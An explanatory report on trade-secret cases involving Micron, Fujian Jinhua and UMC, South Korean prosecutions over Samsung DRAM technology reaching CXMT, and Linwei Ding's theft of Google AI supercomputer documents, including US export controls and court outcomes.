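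American prosecutors have since won a conviction against a Chinese company, the telecoms equipment maker Huawei. In November 2026 a jury found it guilty of bank fraud, conspiring to steal trade secrets and conspiring to violate American sanctions. The jury cleared Huawei of racketeering, the most serious charge, according to Evertiq's *Huawei convicted of stealing trade secret* (2026). Huawei had done business in the United States for years through American subsidiaries with their own staff and records, whereas Fujian Jinhua had a factory in Jinjiang that had not reached full production.

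### Micron's settlements

Micron and UMC announced a worldwide settlement on 25 November 2021 (US time). According to UMC (2021), each company withdrew its complaints against the other, UMC made a one-time payment of an undisclosed amount, and both said they looked forward to doing business together. The settlement ended a dispute that had included lawsuits in California and China and the criminal case in Taiwan.

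TIPLO's *Micron and UMC announced global settlement of trade secret theft dispute* (2021) gives UMC's US fine as NT$60 million. The correct figure is US$60 million, nearly thirty times as much.

In 2020 Micron wanted restitution as well as a fine, and its general counsel asked the court to let the company's civil suit resume so that it could pursue it. Chesney, who was handling both cases, ruled when she sentenced UMC that the civil suit was the better place to calculate any restitution. Because of the settlement, no court ever calculated it.

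Micron settled with Fujian Jinhua in December 2023, three months after closing arguments and two months before the verdict. The two companies dropped all claims against each other.

Micron had commercial reasons to settle, whatever it thought of the evidence. In May 2023 the Chinese government had barred Micron's chips from "critical infrastructure", citing cybersecurity. Micron then promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, visited China. Daily Journal describes the ban as retaliation for the blacklisting of Fujian Jinhua, but the ban came more than four years later, after the United States had restricted chip sales to China much more broadly.

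By settling, Micron also gave up the chance to prove its claims against Fujian Jinhua in a civil trial. It could have won there even after an acquittal, because it would have needed to show only that the company had probably used its secrets.

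## Export controls on Fujian Jinhua and their effect

On 30 October 2018 the US Commerce Department cut Fujian Jinhua off from American suppliers. Two days later the Justice Department made public its criminal charges against the company, which was acquitted more than five years after that. The company had planned to make $6 billion worth of memory chips a year at its new factory in Jinjiang. The factory reportedly stopped production in March 2019.

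### What Commerce had to show

Commerce put Jinhua on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods or technology without a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote who goes on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), the notice that listed Jinhua, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

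American courts apply a similar test to the police. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer must have "specific and articulable facts" to stop and frisk someone on the street. The FBI needed probable cause, a higher standard, to arrest Zhang, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence than that.

The committee and the judge also decided different questions. Prosecutors had to prove that Jinhua knew about a theft, while the committee found only that Jinhua posed a significant risk of *becoming* involved in activities that could harm national security. The committee's notice mentions neither Micron nor stolen secrets. The U.S. Department of Commerce came closer to alleging theft in its press release, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018). It said that Jinhua was about to complete a large DRAM plant, probably using technology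 of American origin, and that the extra output threatened the American companies that supply memory for military systems. In *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, Lawder (2018) reported for Reuters on the fear that cheap Chinese chips would drive those suppliers out of business.

The reasoning behind the listing doesn't depend on what anyone at Jinhua knew. Even if UMC deceived its customer, as the defence claimed at trial, Jinhua could still have undercut Micron with Micron's own technology. So the acquittal doesn't contradict the listing, and the listing isn't evidence that Jinhua stole anything.

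| | Entity List | Criminal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Officials from four or five departments | One judge |
| Standard | Reasonable cause to believe | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| What they had to find | A significant risk to national security | That Jinhua knowingly received a stolen secret, or conspired to steal one |
| Jinhua's right to answer beforehand | None | A full trial |
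| Result | Ban on American supplies, October 2018 | Acquittal, February 2024 |
| What can reverse it | A unanimous vote of the committee | Nothing |

The removal rule matters most for Jinhua, because an acquittal does not take a company off the Entity List and a single department can block its removal.

### Why a memory factory cannot do without its suppliers

The listing required a licence to supply Jinhua with any item covered by American export rules, including software and technical knowledge as well as machines, and officials were to refuse applications by default. Goods already on their way to Jinhua could still be delivered. It was already clear how much damage such a measure could do, because another American export ban had brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE to a virtual standstill earlier in 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Commerce had lifted that ban over the summer.

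A chip factory depends on its equipment makers long after it has bought their machines. Parts inside etching and deposition machines wear out, and the replacements usually come from the company that built the machine. The maker's engineers also install and adjust the machines and diagnose faults. Like spare parts, their technical advice can require an export licence. Each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order, so a factory that lacks a working American machine for one step cannot produce chips, even if it has Dutch and Japanese machines for most of the others.

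Jinhua was unusually exposed because it was still fitting out its factory. An established plant has spare parts in store and staff who know how the machines behave, while Jinhua was still waiting for equipment and had little experience of its own. By UMC's account, the first generation of the manufacturing process had arrived only in September 2018, a month before the listing.

American equipment makers reportedly called their engineers back within days. UMC suspended the partnership, and by early 2019 about 200 of the 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua had returned to Taiwan. The press reported in January 2019 that the plant would stop making DRAM in March.

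UMC's withdrawal may have hurt Jinhua as much as the loss of American parts, since UMC's people were the ones who understood the process. The indictment made public on 1 November is another possible reason for the withdrawal, besides the listing. It also named UMC, which had a large American business to lose and so would have had reason to abandon the project even if Commerce had done nothing. The criminal case probably contributed to the shutdown years before it failed in court.

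### What Jinhua has made since

Jinhua survived and later resumed making chips. People briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia that it has been producing small batches of lower-grade DRAM for consumer electronics with help from Huawei (*China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron*, carried by KrASIA). In November 2024, The Korea Times cited a report in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes that Jinhua and other Chinese makers were selling DDR4, an older type of memory, at half their competitors' prices.

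The firmest evidence is a chip. In October 2025 the analysis company TechInsights published a description of one it had examined, TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 8Gb DDR4 Memory Functional Analysis* (2025). The chip holds 8 gigabits, and Jinhua made it on a 25-nanometre "stacked" process. (The word here describes the shape of the capacitors. It does not mean the stacked memory that feeds AI chips.)

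The 25-nanometre size of Jinhua's chip is curious because UMC's contract with Jinhua was for a 32-nanometre process, while Chen's old plant made Micron's 25-nanometre generation. But 25 nanometres is an obvious next step from 32, other companies have made chips of that size, and Jinhua had seven years to develop it. Comparing the chip's internal structure with Micron's might show more than the size does, but Micron no longer has much reason to pay for that because it dropped its claims against Jinhua in December 2023.

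Jinhua's output is small. Caixin Global's *Memory Shortage Creates Space for China's Lesser-Known Chipmakers* (2025) described ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, as China's only mass producer of DRAM, which leaves Jinhua out. The evidence that Jinhua will grow is an August 2026 forecast by Citrini Research, an investment research firm. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports the firm's estimate that Jinhua's site has room to process 120,000 silicon wafers a month, and that equipment for the first 60,000 should arrive by the end of 2026. Citrini's table has no figure for Jinhua's capacity in 2026 itself, and Jinhua's earlier plans are a reason for caution about its later ones.

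Huawei has also drawn Jinhua into work on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI chips need. Liu and Thurm, in *Huawei Leads Chinese Effort to Compete With Nvidia's AI Chips*, reported that Huawei was leading a state-funded group of Chinese companies that aimed to produce HBM by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* names Jinhua as a member and gives the target as HBM2, a generation the leading makers had long since moved past. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping some from a source it had not named. No public information links that memory to Jinhua.

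### The listing after the acquittal

In November 2024, Han wrote in *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* that Jinhua had "recently emerged from US sanctions". Han may have made this mistake because Jinhua's acquittal that February seemed to end the matter. The company was still under US restrictions, which the Commerce Department tightened on 2 December.

The US Commerce Department later tightened the controls by adding a new label, Footnote 5, to Jinhua's entry. The 2018 listing mainly covered American goods and foreign goods with enough American content, so a foreign company could still sell Jinhua some machines. Footnote 5 extends the licence requirement to many chipmaking machines built abroad with American technology, and to machines that contain a chip made on American-designed equipment. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced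 Computing* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that almost any foreign machine could meet this last condition. Sixteen organisations received the label. The rule largely exempts suppliers based in certain allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have the most important equipment makers outside the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) justifies the stricter ban as a way to keep Jinhua from getting foreign-made items that could support "advanced-node" chips. The notice doesn't mention the acquittal. The committee's rules require a unanimous vote to change an entry, so no department on the committee voted against the stricter ban, nine months after a judge found Jinhua not guilty.

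The chip that TechInsights examined was not close to advanced by Commerce's own measure. One of the two tests for advanced DRAM is a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or 1,900 square nanometres. A DRAM cell usually takes up about six squares, each as wide as the smallest feature. At 25 nanometres:

6 × 25 × 25 = 3,750 square nanometres

That is about twice the limit, which covers processes of roughly 18 nanometres or smaller. Commerce was therefore acting on what Jinhua might make, as it had in 2018.

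### China's measures against Micron

A Chinese court had already restricted Micron's sales before Commerce acted. Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California in December 2017, and the two companies sued Micron for patent infringement in January 2018 in Fuzhou, the capital of Jinhua's home province. That July the Fuzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two of Micron's Chinese subsidiaries to stop selling 26 products while the case went on. WorldECR (2018), a trade-controls journal, overstated the order by describing it as the Chinese government blocking Micron from selling in China. The order came from a court, and Micron said the affected products brought in slightly more than 1 percent of its annual revenue.

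The Fuzhou court issued its order in response to Micron's lawsuit, almost four months before the export ban, although the order is sometimes described as a response to the ban. The order came quickly, and the judges sat in the province that had helped to fund Jinhua. Both facts matter to anyone considering suing a state-backed Chinese company.

The second measure cost Micron far more. On 31 March 2023 China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's products, and on 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator said it had found serious security problems but did not describe them. In June, Micron told investors that about half its revenue from customers based in China was at risk, or a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

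It isn't known whether the Jinhua case influenced China's May 2023 decision against Micron, and the regulator did not mention Jinhua. The timing fits a broader dispute better. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands were adopting their own restrictions in early 2023. The May decision came on the last day of a G7 summit at which leaders discussed economic pressure from China. Micron was also a convenient target because it was the only large American DRAM maker and Chinese buyers could get similar chips from South Korea.

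Micron's history with Jinhua may still have counted against it. Chinese officials could reasonably have blamed Micron's complaints for the loss of a $5.7 billion factory, and Micron settled with Jinhua seven months after the ban. But it would have had the same commercial reasons to settle whatever caused the ban. Without the regulator's internal records, I would treat a link between the Jinhua dispute and the ban as no more than possible.

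### Whether the listing did what the prosecution could not

The prosecution never stopped Jinhua's production, but the Commerce Department's listing, together with UMC's departure, apparently did for years. The best evidence for the listing's effect is a comparison with CXMT. Both companies were founded in 2016, with heavy state backing, to give China its own DRAM. Commerce listed Jinhua in 2018 but did not list CXMT, even when it added 140 organisations in December 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, CXMT had 10 percent of the world market, according to *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Jinhua was selling a type of chip that the industry was moving away from.

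The comparison between Fujian Jinhua and CXMT is rough, since CXMT got its technology and engineers elsewhere and might have done better anyway. I still find it hard to explain such a wide gap without the export controls on Jinhua.

The same comparison counts against the listing as a way to protect Micron. In 2018 Commerce worried that a subsidised Chinese company would flood the market with cheap memory. Six years later Chinese companies were selling DDR4 at half price, led by CXMT, with Jinhua playing a minor role. The listing had held back Jinhua, but demand and state money were still available to CXMT. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reports that CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, as AI data centres drove up memory prices. Citrini expects CXMT to end the year with capacity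 for about 350,000 wafers a month, against Micron's 375,000, though CXMT's older processes get less memory from each wafer.

The ban's cost to Micron depends almost entirely on how much the 2023 restriction had to do with Jinhua. If the two were unrelated, the whole dispute in China cost Micron legal fees and a court order blocking sales worth about 1 percent of its revenue. If Jinhua was a large part of the reason for the restriction, Micron may have lost more in China than Jinhua could have taken from it in many years of competition.

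The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Jinhua lost most of its business without a hearing, on a standard close to the one for a street search, and the trial that might have cleared its name ended 64 months later, after the damage was done. The legal answer is that the listing wasn't a punishment. A government can decide whom its companies may supply, and it can't wait for a verdict when it is trying to prevent harm. That is a fair defence of acting quickly in 2018 but a weaker one of keeping the ban for good, since by 2024 officials had the whole trial record and published no account of whether or how they had weighed it. Washington turned to sanctions again in 2026, in connection with Ding, so the question of fairness will come up in AI cases too.

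The ban may also become less effective over time. According to Citrini, the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua and two other companies to relieve the domestic shortage. Jinhua would still need machines, and a bill before Congress would restrict sales of the advanced chip-printing equipment it needs most. But the U.S. government cannot stop CXMT from giving Jinhua its manufacturing process. CXMT has itself come up in South Korean prosecutions over stolen memory technology.

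## South Korean prosecutions over memory technology passed to Chinese firms

CXMT, the Chinese memory maker that grew while Jinhua's factory stalled, probably benefited far more from stolen technology than Jinhua did. Judges in Seoul have convicted two former Samsung managers over DRAM technology that went to CXMT, and found in both cases that the men used it there. No American court has found that stolen technology was used at Xpeng, AllRide or Jinhua. But CXMT was not on trial, so nobody represented it in court.

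### South Korea's law on national core technology

Under South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, the government designates a technology as "national core technology" if its loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process has that status. Prosecutors usually add charges under the country's unfair competition law, which covers trade secrets in general.

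Economic espionage under section 1831 requires proof of a link to a foreign state. South Korean prosecutors instead have to show that the accused intended the technology to be used abroad or knew that it would be, and the user can be a private company. If Zhang had taken a Korean national core technology to Xpeng in Guangzhou, Xpeng's private ownership would not have mattered.

The Korean law would have helped much less against Jinhua. The American case failed because prosecutors did not prove that the company knew about a theft, and a Korean court would also need proof that the accused knew where the technology came from.

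South Korea's unfair competition law also treats acquiring a trade secret, using it and disclosing it to someone else as separate offences, even when accomplices pass it among themselves, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

In a December 2025 editorial, *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future*, Financial News complained that courts had often punished technology leaks with less than five years in prison or a suspended sentence. It supported an amendment then before the National Assembly that would let prosecutors charge industrial spying for foreign companies as espionage.

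### How the recipe left Samsung

A process recipe plan lists every step in making a chip, in order, with the machine and settings for each. Samsung's plan for 18-nanometre DRAM had about 600 steps. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won ($1.08 billion) developing the process, and in 2016 no other company had it in production.

CXMT began that year in Hefei. Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung estimating the cost of factory equipment, was one of its first Korean hires. In August 2016 he and Kim, another former Samsung manager, presented CXMT's executives with an investment plan for an 18-nanometre process, called the "Hefei Project", according to *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026). Korean news reports give only the surnames of defendants.

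The plan allegedly called for getting Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hiring key engineers by October, finishing development in July 2017 and starting production of 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* attributes this account to the court, but it comes from the prosecution.

CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was poor, Jeon said. Park, an engineer who had worked on the 18-nanometre process at Samsung, improved it. In September 2016, before he resigned, Park copied the process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, which retells reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Prosecutors say he thought Samsung's security staff would notice if he copied files or took photographs. Samsung had issued the notebook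 he used, according to Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.

About 600 steps in twelve pages is around 50 a page, or roughly one line each. A line has room for the machine and the main settings, but little for the reasons behind them. CXMT would have needed engineers who already knew those reasons, and it was hiring such engineers.

CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their old salaries after tax and promised some of them as much as 3 billion won (about $2 million). Prosecutors say three people on CXMT's second development team each received 1.5 to 3 billion won over four to six years (roughly $170,000 to $500,000 a year), three to five times what Samsung paid.

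CXMT's recruits also hid their moves. Samsung bars staff from joining competitors for a time after they leave, so some officially joined a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, or travelled to Hefei through another city. Executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain". Jeon confirmed in court that CXMT's security rules required staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols by WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from leaving the country.

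The paper copy escaped detection for years, but someone at CXMT photographed a printed version of the recipe. Investigators found the photographs in a presentation file when they searched a server over a separate leak of equipment technology. Park told Jeon that he had warned the development chief not to take photographs. Prosecutors later identified Park's handwriting, but he is still in China, where officials have reportedly extended his visa despite an Interpol notice.

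### What CXMT did with it

At Jeon's appeal, prosecutors said that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired an ion implantation specialist, and that the new version was Samsung's. 채 links the 615 steps to Park's arrival but describes him as a process designer, so the two accounts may or may not refer to the same person. The added steps don't prove theft, because a good engineer hired from Samsung might add missing steps without copying Samsung's recipe.

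Diep Anh reports that CXMT's materials were 98.2 percent the same as Samsung's. If that figure comes from a line-by-line comparison of the recipes, engineers could hardly have reproduced them from memory. The figure is weaker evidence of what eventually ran in the factory, because prosecutors also say that CXMT adjusted the stolen data to suit its own equipment and tested the result. Yang reported for Reuters in December 2025 that, according to prosecutors, this work led to CXMT becoming the first Chinese company to produce DRAM of this class, in 2023.

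Jeon's own testimony has to be treated with caution. He told the appeal court that he was "100 percent" sure the recipe was Samsung's, because in 2018 CXMT ordered equipment worth 1.5 trillion won all at once. He argued that no company would do that without a recipe it knew would work. He also testified that CXMT started without basic laboratories and never planned to do its own research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*.

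But Jeon had denied the charges throughout his first trial, and confessed when he was seeking a shorter sentence. He had worked only on processes up to the 40-nanometre generation and said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one. By October, when prosecutors asked about the jump in the number of steps, he said he had only suspected a leak. He first said that former Samsung engineers could rebuild the recipe from memory, and later said that this was impossible. His argument about the equipment order is the most useful part, because it draws on his expertise.

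Prosecutors say that CXMT, in addition to using Samsung as a source, obtained DRAM technology from SK Hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, through a subcontractor in June 2020. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee in a separate case, which concerned camera sensors and job applications to companies including Huawei's chip unit (Wang 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

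### The sentences

| | First trial | Appeal | Retrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 7 years (February 2025) | 6 years (July 2025) | 6 years 4 months (April 2026) |
| Jeon | 7 years (April 2026) | 5 years (October 2026) | |

Kim was CXMT's first development chief. The courts convicted him over documents on seven key steps in deposition, the process of laying thin films on a wafer, and over design data from a Korean equipment supplier. He was also fined 200 million won ($145,000). Reports differ widely on how much he gained. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) puts the figure at hundreds of millions of won, while Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China* puts it at several tens of billions. Both are English versions of Korean reports, and a mistranslated number seems the most likely cause.

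The first appeal court cut Kim's sentence by a year because he had cooperated and had not taken part in leaking Samsung's core material. The Supreme Court then sent the case back because the lower courts had treated disclosing the secrets as part of using them. Counting disclosure separately added four months to the sentence. Prosecutors had sought 20 years, while Kim's lawyer said that CXMT had kept him out of development work and eventually dismissed him, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Seek 20-Year Prison Term for Former Samsung Manager*.

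Jeon's trial court found that he had conspired with others and used Samsung's technology knowing that it had leaked. It did not find that he copied the recipe, although Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reports that he "purportedly stole" the steps. The judges doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets and counted this in his favour, which is unusual in these cases. The appeal court cut his sentence by two years because he had testified in the other trials and had collected equipment data rather than developed the process. Both sides then had a week to appeal to the Supreme Court.

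By December 2025 prosecutors had charged ten people in the wider case, including CXMT's second development chief, and five of the ten were in custody. Apart from Jeon, most say they didn't know the recipe was stolen. One defence lawyer pointed out that the Korean staff talked freely over drinks and on messaging apps, presumably to suggest that a theft would have come up in conversation.

### The estimate of harm

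Prosecutors say the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. According to Financial News, the figure covers the fall in DRAM exports that year. Exports also fall when demand weakens or a Korean rival does better, and sales lost to CXMT can be attributed to the leak only if CXMT could not have made those chips without it.

The prosecutors' larger figure, "tens of trillions of won" for the whole economy, is even less well supported. They justified it by noting that chips make up 20.8 percent of South Korea's exports, but that share indicates how much the country could lose, not how much it did lose. Samsung's development cost of 1.6 trillion won is a better guide to the value of the recipe. Even that is probably more than CXMT saved, since the company still had to make the process work on its own machines.

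### The Chengdu company

Choi Jin-seok, a former executive at both Samsung and Hynix, faced accusations over two projects in China. In June 2023 prosecutors charged him with using Samsung's confidential plant designs to plan a copy of its Xi'an factory. The copy was never built because an investor pulled out. Choi denied the charges.

In September 2024 Seoul police announced that they had arrested Choi and a former Samsung researcher in the second case. They said that Samsung's 20-nanometre DRAM process, which they valued at 4.3 trillion won, had gone to Chengdu Gaozhen, a company Choi had founded with money from the city of Chengdu. The company had made working test chips in 2022 but had not reached mass production. These were police allegations, made at a much earlier stage of proceedings than the findings against Kim and Jeon.

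### How much of CXMT's rise came from the theft

CXMT declined to comment to Reuters on the charges. In 2019 it said its technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009 and whose patents CXMT licensed. That may explain where CXMT started, but Qimonda's processes were several generations behind 18 nanometres. The nearest thing to a defence of the later work comes from the former Samsung engineers on trial, who say they pooled their experience and what they remembered.

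If that were true, CXMT would owe its success more to hiring than to theft. The 12 pages and the 98.2 percent match are strong evidence against this for the 18-nanometre recipe, but they don't show that the recipe was enough. The Hefei plan called for production in August 2018, and prosecutors date mass production of the 18-nanometre chip to 2023, five years late. CXMT did announce a 19-nanometre product in 2019. Samsung took about five years to develop the process from scratch. The recipe evidently did not let CXMT skip the slow work of getting a factory to produce working chips, though a newcomer without it might have taken much longer or failed.

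State money also helped CXMT. Prosecutors put the Chinese local government's investment in the company at 2.6 trillion won, or about $1.8 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China*. But state money alone does not explain CXMT's lead, because Jinhua's founders had promised their company about three times as much, and Chengdu Gaozhen also had a city government behind it. If the allegations about Chengdu Gaozhen are right, access to stolen technology alone does not explain the lead either. Unlike Jinhua, CXMT could also keep buying American machines after 2018.

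Dividing the credit into percentages would be a mistake, because each cause made the others more effective. According to Jeon, the recipe made it safe to spend 1.5 trillion won on equipment at once. The equipment was useless without engineers who could run it, and CXMT could afford those engineers because the state was paying.

The evidence suggests that the theft accounts for a large part of CXMT's early progress, probably some years of it. The evidence linking it to CXMT's later success is much weaker. The copied recipe, 12 notebook pages written in 2016, was for one generation of chip. CXMT's newest products are only distantly related to it, and the company's 2026 profits came from a worldwide memory shortage. Prosecutors say the theft also laid the groundwork for CXMT's work on the stacked memory that AI chips use, but no Chinese company was making that memory in volume by late November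 2026. Estimates of CXMT's share of the DRAM market in 2026 range from about 5 percent, in 유 (2026), *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*, to 10 percent, in Tom's Hardware and China Daily.

Samsung may yet be able to bring a case against CXMT itself. TechSpot reports that legal experts believe Samsung could take the sworn testimony from Seoul to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports. CXMT would then have to defend its manufacturing process with its own records or risk losing the American market.

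## Google and Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2026

For about a year from May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, pasted company documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, largely because of when Ding had taken the files, but let the theft convictions stand.

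### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so a data centre divides the work of training it among thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, and expensive hardware sits idle if the network is slow or the software divides the work badly. Google buys graphics processors (GPUs) and also designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). It builds the machines, network cards and software that join both kinds of chip into supercomputers.

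Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025):

| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets and internal specifications for the main parts of the TPU chip |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems |
| 3 | Design documents for the software that manages TPUs and divides work among them |
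| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems |
| 5 | Design documents for the software that does the same job for GPUs |
| 6 | Specifications for a chip on Google's SmartNIC, a card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor |
| 7 | Design documents for the SmartNIC's networking software |

The pages included no model weights, so someone who had all of them could not have run Gemini, Google's AI model. But they would have had detailed descriptions of the machines Google trains it on.

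Published counts of the files vary, partly because the prosecutors' total rose from more than 500 to more than 1,000. At trial, the total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that prosecutors claimed 105 of those documents, about one in twelve, as trade secrets.

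In the Apple case, prosecutors charged Zhang over a single schematic, which spared them most of the argument about what was secret. Ding's prosecutors took on that argument for 105 documents, which they grouped into seven counts. The same office had charged Levandowski with a separate count for each document.

### The job offer and the start-up

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, according to The Wire China, a news magazine whose account of the trial quotes many of his messages. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, without success. One company thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another worried that Google built so much of its infrastructure for itself that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

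That worry applies to the documents too, because a design that depends on Google's own chips and software may be of limited use to a company that has neither. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, went further at trial and called it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents.

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a small Beijing company that worked on ways to train AI without pooling private data. On 21 May he uploaded the first 129 files. In June Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and shares. By the end of July Ding had uploaded nearly 600 files, including 55 of the alleged trade secrets.

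That August, Yuan asked whether Ding knew Moma, Google's internal website, and whether he would tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that it applied to the documents but not to knowledge, once a person had left the job. He was then uploading documents that were, by his own account, confidential. The law draws roughly the same line between a trade secret and a skill.

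Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 while still working for Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Yuan and Ding began planning a supercomputer for training large language models, preferably with Nvidia chips. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and tried to raise between $5 million and $8 million. IDG Capital, Sequoia's Chinese arm and Sinovation Ventures all declined to invest. Sinovation said the pitch omitted too many technical points and needed more detail on implementation.

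By then Ding had uploaded most or all of his files, which were full of implementation detail. Either he was holding that detail back from investors or he had not worked out how to use it.

He left Rongshu in late April 2023 and turned Zhisuan into a company of his own. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. MiraclePlus pays $300,000 for 7 percent of each company it accepts. According to prosecutors, Ding submitted a video explaining technology that Google had built. They also say he listed as a reference a Google vice-president who had never met him, and that he had created the email address he gave for the vice-president. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address asking for a call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

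Ding did not begin seeking Chinese state support in earnest until that autumn. In November he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and told Lu Qi that the company would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if Lu took part. He also met officials at a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed an agreement with a research institute at a university in Sichuan to apply jointly for government projects. Ding also circulated slides that cited Beijing's policies for developing AI.

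On 24 November he pitched the company at MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing. His slides described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a platform of tens of thousands of AI chips, and listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, among his prospective customers. A Zhisuan document from the same week said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

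In December he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese governments use such programmes to offer salaries, research money and laboratories to specialists who bring their knowledge from abroad. Ding wrote that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding on a small matter and let him off. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded files to a second private account. Google's security staff noticed 66 files, some with information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him.

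Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, called Ding by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in China, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and Ding looked dishevelled. Ding said he had no other job, was not looking for one, and had saved the files as evidence of his work. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything confidential, then closed the case. More than a thousand files that Ding had uploaded earlier were still in his other account.

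Google had a system that should have exposed the trip. It compares the location of an employee's network connection with the doors the employee's badge has opened, and is supposed to alert the security team to a mismatch. Ding had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December. Nobody at Google acted on the discrepancy. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office.

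The way Ding copied the files explains part of the earlier failure. He pasted text and screenshots into notes, which removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's software uses to identify sensitive files leaving the network. That software records about six million uploads and downloads a day. It logged Ding's uploads, but nobody looked at them for 19 months.

At the end of December, someone outside Google told the company about the investor day in Beijing. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff suspended Ding's access within an hour. He came to the office the next morning on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google reviewed his activity and this time found the uploads.

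Google's own systems led it only to the 66 files, and an outsider's tip led it to the rest, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks such cases, called the company's work on insider threats "horrific". These weaknesses did not defeat the prosecutors' case, because the law requires only reasonable protection, and Google had badges, logs, training and restricted access to the documents.

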